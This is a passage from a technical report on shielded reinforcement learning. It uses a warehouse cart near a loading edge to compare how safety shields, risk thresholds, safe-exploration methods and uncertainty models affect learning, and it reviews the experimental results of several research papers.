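Applying φ(*s*, *a*) to every action *a* gives exactly the safe actions. For example, in the cart's state of 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, φ might turn the proposals brake, coast and accelerate into brake, coast and brake. The repeated brake doesn't change the maximum, which is still the larger of the values of braking and coasting. Both equations therefore take the same maximum in every state, and because *γ* is below 1, they have the same unique solution.

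### How far the premises hold

The proof assumes a perfect shield, but most shields are stricter. If a sound shield allows only some of the safe actions, the same argument holds with the maximum taken over that smaller set, so the algorithm converges to the best policy the shield allows. Under the 1.2 m rule, that is the best policy that never docks.

The cart doesn't need a perfect shield, however. The final return stays the same as long as the shield allows every action that one optimal safe policy takes from the starting point onward. The grid with 10 cm cells meets this weaker condition, but the barrier function with *g* = 0.25 doesn't, because it blocks the last coasting step of the ideal approach. An engineer usually can't check the condition in advance, because that requires knowing an optimal policy.

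A safe start is easy to arrange for a cart that begins each run at a standstill, but harder for a robot whose shield takes over mid-manoeuvre.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics do not change, but a load can change how the cart brakes. Suppose a heavy pallet reduces the cart's braking from 2 to 1.2 m/s², so the cart needs 1.67 m to stop from top speed. If the shield is still designed for 2 m/s², a loaded cart can go over the edge. If the engineer designs the shield for the heaviest pallet, it blocks the ideal approach for an empty cart, which is still at full speed 1.5 m from the edge. Adding the load's weight to the state solves this problem if the cart can measure that weight. A shield that becomes more permissive as the robot collects data is also changing, so the theorem does not cover it until the changes stop.

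Finally, the theorem describes what happens as training continues indefinitely, but a robot can train for only a limited number of hours. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. Their examples of convergent algorithms include Q-learning with a table of values, but most robots learn with neural networks, which generally lack convergence proofs.

### Experiments with near-perfect shields

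To test the idea, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car drives to a goal between four pillars and inside a square wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, also inside a wall. Touching a pillar or crossing a wall is a violation. The car's sensors return 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second. That is too many to calculate the largest safe set exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate a shield.

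They built two versions. One looks up a learned safety value and overrides the policy if the value is too low. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned backup policy, and allows the action if the car slows almost to a stop without a violation. They trained the task policy with each version using SAC, on five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task.

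The simulating shield allowed no violations in any run. The shield that relied on the learned value allowed some, because the network makes errors, but fewer than CPO or SAC without a shield. In the goal task, both shielded learners reached about the same return as unshielded SAC. In the circle task, the learner with the simulating shield reached a clearly higher return than unshielded SAC, and sooner.

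These results support the theorem's practical implication for nearly perfect shields. But the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The backup policy behind the shield was trained separately for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policy. Unprotected training is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would need protection during those steps too. The simulating shield could also predict the car's movements with the same program that then produced them, which no shield can do in a warehouse. For the other shield, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept those with the highest return and fewest violations.

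The experiments did not include a deliberately over-strict shield, so they do not show how quickly the return falls as a shield blocks more safe actions.

### Whether blocking slows learning or speeds it up

A robot with fewer actions to try may need less time to find the best one, which is how Oh and colleagues explain the shielded learner's faster progress in the circle task. Driving fast along the circle pulls the car toward the wall, so an unshielded learner wastes many episodes on collisions, while the shielded one spends that time on useful driving. In the goal task, the shortest path often misses the pillars anyway, and the shield affected learning speed less.

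Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that shielded learners converged about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, and performed better at the start. But they note that unsafe actions sometimes give an unshielded learner a better understanding of the dynamics. For example, a cart that has gone over the edge from 0.9 m has more information about its brakes than one that has always stopped early.

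Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, also recommend blocking "non-permissible" actions, including safe ones, that cannot lead to an optimal result. When the cart stands still 5 m from the edge, braking is safe but wastes a step, so it can never be part of the fastest docking. A rule that forbids braking there is over-strict by this report's definition, because braking would do no harm, but the rule takes away nothing useful to the learner. Politowicz and colleagues report that shields of this kind made learning more efficient in three standard test problems.

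Politowicz and colleagues' shield is a list, written by the user, of actions that are unsafe or not permitted in certain states. It needs no model and no calculation beforehand. The list may be incomplete, because the learner is supposed to generalise from it. To connect safety with reward, they assume that every unsafe action ends the episode and receives the lowest possible reward, and they conclude that an optimal policy can never include an unsafe action.

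That conclusion fails for the cart. Suppose each step earns −1 and crossing the edge earns −1.1, the lowest reward of all. From 1.5 m at top speed, driving over the edge then gives a total reward of −8.1 and docking gives −10, so the learner would generalise wrongly wherever the user's list has a gap. The argument holds if no reward before the failure is negative and success still earns a positive reward, or if the penalty is large enough. But having to choose such a penalty brings back the difficulty that constraints were meant to avoid.

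The method also relies on the user knowing which actions are useless. If the user wrongly believes that the cart should start braking 2 m from the edge and lists coasting past that point as non-permissible, the cart can never discover the ideal approach. Politowicz and colleagues restrict their analysis to deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result.

This evidence suggests that restricting a robot's actions speeds learning when the blocked actions are dangerous or useless, and slows or prevents it when the robot needs those actions. The number of blocked actions alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

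### What the learner records after a correction

Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m and 1.2 m/s, and the shield brakes instead, for a reward of −1. The learning program now has to store this experience, and it can do so in four ways, which Krasowski and colleagues compared:

| Method | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerate | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | Accelerate | −1 minus a penalty |
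| Executed action | Brake | −1 |
| Both | Accelerate, and separately brake | −1 minus a penalty, and −1 |

The simplest method stores the proposed action. The program then credits acceleration with the result of braking and learns that both actions are equally good in this state. This is correct while the shield is on, because both proposals lead to braking. The theorem on permissive shields also assumes this. But the learner has no reason to brake by itself, and without the shield, accelerating here sends the cart over the edge.

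Storing the executed action credits the outcome to the action that caused it. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for video games, and also leaves out unsafe actions when estimating how good the next state is. But the program never collects data on the blocked action, and it may store an action that the policy would hardly ever have chosen. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can learn from actions that another policy chose, while on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the data come from the current policy.

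### Replacing, projecting and masking

How the shield corrects an unsafe action also affects what the robot explores. If the shield substitutes a random safe action, exploration spreads evenly over the safe actions. If it uses a fixed backup controller, the robot tries the backup action especially often. If it chooses the safe action nearest to the proposed one (projection), the robot spends a disproportionate share of its time at the limit of what the shield allows. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row with projection quickly left the robot with very few safe actions.

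Masking, which hides unsafe actions from the policy, is simple with three actions, but with a continuous range the program needs a convenient way to describe the safe part. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a version in which the allowed range must have the same centre as the full range. Suppose the cart could choose any acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s², and everything from −2 to 0 were safe. The centre of the full range is −0.5, so the mask could allow only −1 to 0. It would block half of the safe range, including the hardest braking. The shape of the mask makes the rule too strict, even though the model and the safe set are exact.

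In their benchmark, first published in 2022 and revised in 2023, they tested all three corrections on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that has to hover while random disturbances push it around. Every shield used the same safe set. They trained five standard algorithms with ten random seeds each. All shielded learners avoided violations completely, and replacement performed best on average. The quadrotor results after training, with the proposed action stored, show how much the ranking depends on the algorithm. Values closer to zero are better:

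| Correction | PPO with continuous actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.90 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| Replacement by a backup controller | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.16 |

Masking was the best correction for TD3, another off-policy algorithm, and the worst for PPO. The shielded versions have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.11, so several of the differences between corrections are within the noise. The gap between shielded and unshielded learners is much larger than these deviations.

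Penalising the policy whenever the shield intervened gave the best results on average. The effect was strongest for PPO with discrete actions. When a backup controller replaced unsafe actions, the penalty reduced the intervention rate from 41% to 1% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.19. For PPO with continuous actions and the same backup controller, it reduced the intervention rate from 27% to 8%, but the score fell slightly, from −0.27 to −0.31. A penalty makes the policy less dependent on the shield but doesn't always improve its performance on the task. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a learner may exploit a badly chosen penalty.

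Storing the executed action raised PPO's intervention rate from 2% to 82% and lowered its score from −0.13 to −0.42 in the tests with discrete actions and replacement by a random safe action. The same change made no difference for SAC, which had a score of −0.15 and an intervention rate of 5% in both cases. This fits the explanation that PPO needs data from its own current policy. A poor result with a shield may therefore be due to which action is stored, and an engineer should check this before loosening the safety rule.

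Based on these tests, Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement with a penalty as a simple starting point. They advise against projection unless a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists, partly because small numerical errors can leave the calculation without a solution. They tested two stabilisation tasks in simulation and say the comparison needs repeating on more complex tasks.

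### Risk thresholds, and removing the shield after training

Changing a shield's risk threshold directly varies its strictness. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting the other snake off. The shield calculates the risks while the snake travels to the next crossing, and usually finishes within a second if it looks no more than 17 steps ahead. It blocks any direction whose risk exceeds an absolute threshold *λ*, but if every direction does, it still allows the safest one.

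With *λ* = 0.01 the shield forbids almost any risk, and with *λ* = 0.5 it blocks only directions that are more likely than not to end in a collision. In some versions, called informed shields, the learner also receives a reward of −100 for each blocked direction. The researchers trained one snake to concentrate on apples and another to take risks by cutting off its opponent, each for 270,000 steps.

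All shielded learners collected more reward during training than the unshielded one. Among the informed shields, the stricter threshold gave slightly lower rewards for the cautious snake. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to the shield blocking access to apples because of a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first. A shield prevents lost games from the first episode, so the shielded learners' higher reward during training doesn't prove that their policies learned more.

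Their test of the risk-taking snake after training separates the two. They let each learned policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at *λ* = 0.01:

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| *λ* = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| *λ* = 0.01, informed | 776 | 919 |
| *λ* = 0.5, informed | 741 | 925 |

When the four policies played with the shield on, their results were hard to tell apart, since chance alone would produce differences of around a dozen wins. The policy trained without protection did just as well as the others once it had a shield. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the shield during play, and training with it added little.

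The ranking changes when the policies play without the shield. The policy trained without a shield won 870 games, while the one trained with an ordinary shield won only 698. The ordinary shield had blocked dangerous directions without giving any negative reward, so the learner had no data from which to learn to avoid them. The −100 penalty for blocked directions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this penalty is harder to learn from than an actual crash because it applies to directions that might lead to a collision several steps later.

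The stricter threshold, *λ* = 0.01, slightly lowered the reward during training but produced a safer policy once the shield was removed. In the tests without a shield, the informed learner trained with *λ* = 0.01 won 776 games, against 741 for the one trained with *λ* = 0.5. For the cautious snake, it also had far fewer collisions. A strict shield blocks more directions, so an informed learner receives more warnings from it.

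Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a robot trained with a shield should keep using it, so an engineer can't remove the cart's shield after training to save computing time. If the cart must later work without a shield, the engineer has to teach the policy about the edge separately, for example through falls in a simulator, and test it there with the shield switched off.

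## Rules that loosen as the robot learns

A shield designed before training has to allow for everything the engineer doesn't yet know, so it is usually stricter than necessary. One remedy is to relax it as data come in, which is easy for the cart's brakes. A shield designed for the heaviest pallet blocks the ideal approach even when the cart is empty. To avoid this, the cart can brake once in the middle of the floor at the start of each run to measure its deceleration. If the result is 2.0 ± 0.1 m/s², the shield can use 1.9 m/s² for the rest of the run and require 1.05 m to stop from top speed instead of 1.67 m.

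### Why a strict rule can stay strict

This stops working when the cart can get the missing information only by going where the rule forbids. Suppose the last metre of floor before the edge is a steel plate, nobody has measured its grip, and the station stands on it. A cautious shield has to assume that the wheels may slide, so it stops the cart before the plate. However many runs the cart makes, it collects no readings from the plate that could justify relaxing the rule. If the plate grips as well as concrete, the rule is too strict, but nobody can find that out from the cart's log.

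The engineer could switch the shield off and test the plate directly. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below *p*, the engineer needs enough successes to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This takes 59 trials without a failure for a risk below 5%, 299 for a risk below 1%, as mentioned earlier, and almost 3,000 for a risk below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the 5% threshold requires 93 trials instead of 59.

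The trials are dangerous. If the true risk is 5%, the engineer should expect to wreck about three carts in 59 trials. Even a manoeuvre with a risk of 1%, well within the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials. Those 59 trials also test only one manoeuvre. If the engineer divides the plate into ten cells and the speed into 20 levels, the three actions make 600 combinations, and testing each of them 59 times takes 35,400 trials.

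The same arithmetic limits programs that check an action by simulating it many times. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) argues that such checks are impractical, using Bastani and colleagues' slightly different version of the formula. For 99% confidence and a risk of 1 in 100,000, that formula requires about 460,000 samples per check. Goodall gives about 46,000, which is the figure for a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the correction strengthens the argument.

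### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Before the first trial, *n* is zero and the formula supports no claim. Suppose two warehouses are identical except that one has oil spilled on the plate. Until the cart touches the plate, its data are the same in both, so a program that relies only on data must approve the first attempt in both or in neither. The argument applies to every first action, even the first use of the brakes, because no data yet rule out that they are wired to the motor.

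Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown dynamics. Before training begins, their method needs a model that predicts the next state and a known bound on the model's error. It also needs at least one policy that meets the safety limit, with some margin, under any dynamics within that bound. The model can come from a simulator or recorded runs, but the bound is harder to obtain because recorded runs give little information about places the robot has never visited.

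A policy that stops the cart before the plate would qualify. The remaining question is how the cart can then move onto the plate without a gamble.

### Exploring only where the robot can come back

In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that a robot should explore only as long as it can probably return to where it started. This is stricter than requiring recoverability. A robot that has driven down a steep ramp into an empty basement is in a recoverable state, because it can stand there forever without breaking any rule. But if it can't climb out, it will learn nothing more about the rest of the building.

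The method can be broken down into five steps:

1. Assign a probability to each model of the dynamics that might be true.
2. Propose a plan for exploring.
3. Calculate the probability, averaged over the models, that the robot can return to the start from wherever the plan takes it.
4. Reject the plan if this probability is below a chosen threshold.
5. Carry out the most informative of the remaining plans, update the probabilities and start again.

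The cart has no reverse gear, so someone has to put it back at the start, but suppose for this example that it has one. The engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the cart's motor is strong enough to climb the basement ramp. If the threshold is 95%, the program rejects any plan that leads down the ramp.

There is also a low kerb on the main floor. A strong motor always gets the cart over it, a weak one succeeds once in ten attempts, and a failed attempt leaves the cart where it was. The program allows the cart to try. If the cart succeeds, the probability that the motor is strong rises to

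0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

and the program now allows the ramp. The cart has collected evidence about a risky place in a harmless one, as it did when it measured its brakes in the middle of the floor. This works only because the engineer knew how success at the kerb relates to success on the ramp. There also remains a 4% chance that the cart will end up stuck in the basement.

Returnability alone doesn't prevent harm on the way, since a robot can knock someone over and still be able to return. It has to be combined with a rule about which places are safe.

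### Expanding the safe set

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) combined the two for a robot that knows how it moves but not which places are safe. Each place has a safety value that must not fall below a limit, and the robot learns the value by visiting. To avoid having to test every place separately, the method assumes that the value changes gradually, at no more than a known rate per metre. It then proceeds as follows:

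1. Start with a few places known to be safe.
2. Measure the safety value at one of them, allowing for measurement error.
3. Certify each new place where the value would still meet the limit if it fell at the maximum rate all the way there.
4. Leave out places that the robot can't reach, or can't return from, without leaving the certified set.
5. Choose the next measurement from the places that might enlarge the set, starting with the most uncertain, and stop when none are left.

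The cart's safety value could be the grip of the floor, expressed as a coefficient of friction. Braking at 2 m/s² takes a coefficient of about 0.2, and the engineer sets the limit at 0.3 to keep something in reserve. Suppose the cart measures 0.8 ± 0.1 at a point 2 m from the edge, and the grip changes by at most 0.2 per metre. The true value there is at least 0.7, so it can fall by 0.4 before it reaches the limit:

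(0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 2 m

One reading certifies the floor up to the edge, including the plate. If the engineer assumes a maximum slope of 0.4 per metre, the same reading certifies only 1 m of floor, up to where the plate begins.

The cart may still reach the plate under the stricter slope. It can drive up to the joint, measure again and, if the reading is still 0.8 ± 0.1, certify another metre, though it has to stop twice as often. But a slightly more cautious assumption can stop exploration altogether if the cart can take measurements only at floor markers 1 m apart. With an assumed slope of 0.5, the guaranteed value at the next marker is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is below the limit, so the set never grows.

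Measurement error has a similar effect near the limit. A reading of 0.38 ± 0.1 is not enough to certify anything, because the true value could be as low as 0.28. If the errors are random and independent, averaging four readings halves the uncertainty to 0.05, and the cart can advance another 15 cm.

Assuming too small a slope is more dangerous. Grip might change abruptly at the joint between concrete and steel. If the friction coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.15 within a centimetre, the assumption of 0.2 per metre was wrong, and the program has certified a plate on which the cart can't brake at its usual rate. The calculation can't reveal this error because the slope is one of its inputs, so someone has to inspect the joint.

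Even with a correct slope, the robot can't discover every safe place. If a strip of oil crosses an aisle, the floor behind it may be safe, but no chain of certified places leads there. The guarantee by Vignola and colleagues has the same limitation, because it compares the final policy only with those the robot could reach from an initial safe policy through a continuous series of safe ones. They also note that earlier methods for finite sets of states, including the two described here, offer strong guarantees but don't scale well to continuous problems.

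### Shields based on interval estimates

Many risks don't follow a gradual pattern the way grip on a floor may. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead specify in advance which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For a drone, they would specify that wind can push it one cell east, but not how often this happens. A shield with a risk threshold needs those probabilities, so the program estimates them while the robot learns and recalculates the shield from time to time.

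The program counts how often each action has led to each next state, and from these counts it calculates an interval for each probability. One of the methods they tested uses Hoeffding's inequality. After *n* attempts, the true probability lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For a margin of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, this takes 185 attempts, and halving the margin takes four times as many. Brorholt and colleagues want all the intervals to be correct at once with a probability of 90%, so they have to divide the remaining 10% among all uncertain transitions. With 4,000 transitions, the ten-point margin would already take 565 attempts at each action.

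They also tested two methods without this guarantee. Their default method starts with a wide interval and narrows it faster. The other uses a single estimate instead of an interval.

A shield can handle uncertainty about risk cautiously or optimistically. Suppose an action's risk of leading to an unsafe state is somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the application's limit is 20%. A cautious shield, which Brorholt and colleagues call robust, uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. If further data narrowed the range to between 12% and 16%, both would allow the action, but only the optimistic shield lets the robot collect those data by trying it.

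By default, the shield allows an action if the robot can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability, even in the worst case the intervals permit. If no action passes, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's. At the start of training, this fallback applies almost everywhere because every action looks too risky.

### What happened in five environments

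Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations, repeating each run 100 times, in five simulated environments:

| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal, with a risk of slipping toward it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals of different value without falling into holes |
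| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follow it for 100 steps |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged into it |

The learner used Q-learning, and the program updated the shield every 1,000 episodes. In most environments, the learner had about as many unsafe episodes during training as it did with a shield calculated from the true probabilities. Learners without a shield were generally less safe, particularly in the crossroads and gravity environments, even though they received a large penalty for each violation.

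The first update usually changed the shield the most. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, the reward dropped temporarily after updates, because the policy had adapted to the old shield and now faced an effectively different environment. Oh and colleagues' theorem on permissive shields doesn't cover this situation.

A map of the states the agents visited in antlion showed the data trap. The agent using cautious intervals found the goal but kept to narrow paths, while the agent using the single estimate hardly left the area around the start. The formula for the single estimate may explain why. If an untried action has one safe and one unsafe outcome, the program starts by giving each a probability of 50%. With the setting used in the tests, it takes 162 safe attempts to bring the estimated risk down to 5%. The shield is unlikely to allow that many attempts at an action whose estimated risk starts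 at 50%.

In the aircraft environment, the cautious shield produced a less safe final policy. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and follows it often, which narrows that route's intervals. A safer route that the agent has hardly tried still has wide intervals, so it looks worse.

Suppose that after many flights the program estimates the risk of route A at 7% to 9%. Route B has a true risk of 3%, but after a few attempts its estimated range is still 0% to 30%. The cautious shield assumes the worst and uses the upper bounds, 9% and 30%. Both exceed the 5% limit, so the fallback allows only A, the more dangerous route, and the range for B never narrows. The optimistic shield uses the lower bounds, 7% and 0%, so it blocks A and sends the aircraft along B.

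How often the program updates the shield also matters, but no frequency was best everywhere. In aircraft, 12.9% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with one every 2,000, possibly because early updates commit the agent to a route based on less data. In gravity, the frequent updates produced no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32, while the infrequent ones produced a reward of 12.92 with 8.2% of episodes unsafe.

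### How far ahead the shield looks

The number of steps over which the shield calculates the risk had an even larger effect in two of the environments. The risk limit was 5% in every row of this table, and the figures describe the final policies:

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
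| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

When the shield looks six steps ahead, the risks it accepts add up to an almost 50% chance of an unsafe episode. Looking 200 steps ahead reduces unsafe episodes to 1.5% but leaves almost no reward. Reporting only that the shield has "a 5% limit" therefore omits the look-ahead, which affected the results most.

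In the gravity task, the change is gradual as the look-ahead grows, so the engineer can choose a compromise. The crossroads task allows no compromise, because the agent commits to a road at the first step. With a look-ahead of up to 75 steps, the shield lets it take the dangerous road. From 100 steps, the length of the road, the agent always takes the safe one. In the aircraft task, episodes end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that makes no difference.

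### Exploring outside the shield

A cautious shield blocks actions the robot has hardly tried as well as actions that have often gone wrong. Brorholt and colleagues found that if a shield adapts only to data from permitted actions, large parts of the environment may therefore stay closed even if they are safe. To avoid this, they gave the learner a 5% chance at each step of bypassing the shield and picking at random from all actions, including blocked ones.

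When the agent's random actions were limited to those the shield allowed, it eventually stopped trying new ones after the shield found an acceptable route. In some environments, this route was good enough and the reward hardly changed. In the antlion and gravity environments, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

The drawback is that the shield no longer protects the robot at every step of training. In a 100-step episode, the learner takes about five random actions without any check. When the cart in the earlier example has coasted to 0.38 m from the edge at 1.2 m/s, only braking can save it. With this exploration rule, there is about a 1 in 30 chance that it coasts or accelerates instead and goes over. The published comparison of the two ways to explore covers the reward and safety of the final policies, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the unshielded actions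 caused during training.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest two improvements for future work. The random choice could favour actions with little data, so that each risk yields more information. The shield could also start out optimistic and become stricter later. That would put most of the risk at the beginning, which is tolerable in a grid world but not at a loading edge.

### Two methods for continuous movement

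Counting transitions works for a few thousand states, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. Vignola et al. and Goodall instead use Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state with a margin of error. The margin is small near existing data and grows farther from it. As the robot collects data, the margins shrink and the safety check lets the robot do more.

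Vignola and colleagues apply the check to whole policies. Before training, the program draws many random models of the dynamics compatible with the prior knowledge. It later corrects them to keep them within the current margins of error. The robot may use a policy only if its expected cost stays below the limit by some margin in every model.

The proof requires at least one of the random models to be close to the truth. The number of models needed is calculated the same way as the trial counts. If one in a hundred random models is close enough, a sample of 299 will include at least one of these with 95% confidence. But this share can fall exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state, so the theory can require very many models. The experiments used 30 models, or five when neural networks replaced the Gaussian processes.

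A second constraint makes the robot explore. Each policy must pass through states where the model is still uncertain, and the total uncertainty across those states must reach a set amount. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the constraint has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy can reach the set amount, because the model is then accurate enough for all the policies that the safety constraint allows. In a test with a simulated pendulum, this approach led to a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing the reward.

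The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, from the start of training through to the final policy. Because this limits only the average cost, a single episode can still exceed the limit. The main simulated tests sampled their models with a faster procedure that the theorem doesn't cover. The robot stayed within its cost limit throughout these tests, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded it.

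Vignola and colleagues also tested the method on a real, remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres to a target. The safety budget limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 per second. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the experiment was repeated with three random seeds. The car improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while the version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that another car would stay within its budget, because the method used neural networks here and Vignola and colleagues state that their theorems don't apply to that version.

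Goodall checks single actions, using the backup test described earlier for the cart. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the program predicts a region instead of a point at each step, and the whole region has to pass the test. With more data, the regions shrink and more actions pass.

The engineer has to supply the backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the robot safe forever, and the robot must start in one of these states. The proof adds up a small permitted risk for each step. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds only once the model's error margins are reliable. Goodall ran each of ten simulated tasks five times, and there were violations early in training, before the margins were reliable, but none in any task at the end of training.

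Enforcing safety sometimes lowered performance. In a task that rewarded a cart for reaching a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded learner scored 30.7. CPO, which limits safety violations only on average, scored 152.0 but dropped the pole in 2% of cases. With a shield based on the exact dynamics, the learner scored 65.1, so both the strict safety requirement and the uncertainty about the dynamics may have lowered the score, although scores varied a lot between runs.

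The hardest test was a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright and safe, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small set of states where that controller is known to be safe. Better data about the dynamics would not necessarily have helped, because the shield allows an action only if the backup controller can then bring the robot back into that set.

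| Method | Known before training | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues | Which transitions are possible | None during training, because random actions bypass the shield | Simulation |
| Vignola and colleagues | A model, a bound on its error and a safe policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | Simulation; race car with a version outside the theorems |
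| Goodall | A backup controller and a set in which it is safe | Minimum probability of no violation, once the model is reliable | Simulation |

### Taking the risks somewhere else

An engineer can also let the robot make its dangerous mistakes in a simulator, where 299 trials may take minutes and a fall damages nothing. But those trials measure only the risk in the simulator. If an engineer has entered a grip of 0.8 for the steel plate, 10,000 successful dockings contain no information about the real plate. A simulator is more useful for questions that don't depend on the unmeasured grip. For instance, the cart can learn to dock on every grip from 0.3 to 0.9, so that one real measurement is enough to select the right policy.

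Simulated physics can differ greatly from real physics, even for a modest task. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, had three coding agents (language models that write and run programs) develop policies for robot arms. One task was to push a T-shaped block into a target area. All three agents solved it in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues point to friction, contact and object movements, which vary between trials and between machines. These were task failures rather than accidents, but a safety rule tested only in the same simulator would depend on the same simulated physics.

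Their system avoids the data trap another way, by making mistakes on the real robot less harmful and easy to recover from. Before training, the coding agents and a human set limits on the robot's positions and movements that leave enough room for the task. If the robot exceeds a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the system automatically resets the scene. The limits stay fixed while the agents improve the policy, but the agents can try different learning methods within them. This resembles the bounded exploration that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed.

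With eight robots working in parallel, the agents took about 40 minutes to reach a near-perfect success rate at inserting pins into 4 mm holes, compared with more than an hour and a half with one robot. The target was 50 successes in a row, which supports a failure rate below about 6% at 95% confidence if the policy is fixed and the trials are independent. The claim is weaker if the agents test many policies until one passes, because a mediocre policy can pass by luck.

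Fixed limits and resets suit tasks in which the worst mistake inside the limits is a dropped pin or a misplaced block. They would not help at an unprotected loading edge, where the cart has to enter the dangerous area to do its job. The engineer can put a padded barrier at the edge during training. The cart can then collect its data on the real plate, and 299 dockings at 30 seconds each take about two and a half hours. Hitting the barrier counts as a failed trial, but the cart does not have to be replaced. The barrier must stay in place until a policy that no longer changes has passed all 299 trials.

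## What a passed check does not cover

When the cart is 0.5 m from the edge and moving at 1.2 m/s, the exact shield lets it coast for another step. The cart is then 0.38 m from the edge and needs 0.36 m to stop. But suppose that rain has blown in through the loading door and the wet floor halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s². The largest safe set is now

d ≥ v²/2

so the cart needs 0.72 m. It brakes as hard as it can and goes over the edge less than 0.4 s later, at about 0.8 m/s. (On this floor it was already too late at 0.5 m.) The shield's calculation contained no error, but its proof applied to a floor on which the cart brakes at 2 m/s².

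Every safety proof has conditions of this kind. The model has to describe what the robot and its surroundings can do, the sensors have to report the state accurately, and the rule has to capture the danger. "Never cross the edge" misses the danger if the cart stops 2 cm short and its loose stack of boxes slides off onto somebody below. Every reading of *d* was above zero, so the cart did not break the rule. Better wording could cover the load too, but even a well-worded rule can fail if the model or the sensors are wrong.

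### What the model has to include

A model conforms to the real system if it includes everything that system can do. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, state this condition exactly. If *T* gives the real transition probabilities and *T′* those in the model, then for all states *s* and *s′* and every action *a*

T(s, a, s′) > 0 ⇒ T′(s, a, s′) > 0

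When this holds, a shield that keeps the modelled robot out of forbidden states also keeps the real robot out of them. The model's probabilities can be wrong, as long as it includes every possible transition. In the cart's model, one step of braking from 1.2 m/s leads to 1.0 m/s. On the wet floor it leads to 1.1 m/s, a transition the model doesn't include.

Extra transitions in the model can only make such a shield stricter. But if the rule also requires the robot to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions. Suppose the model includes a gate that sometimes opens, but the real gate is welded shut. The shield could then let the cart into a lane where this gate is the only way to the station, and the cart would stay short of the edge but never dock.

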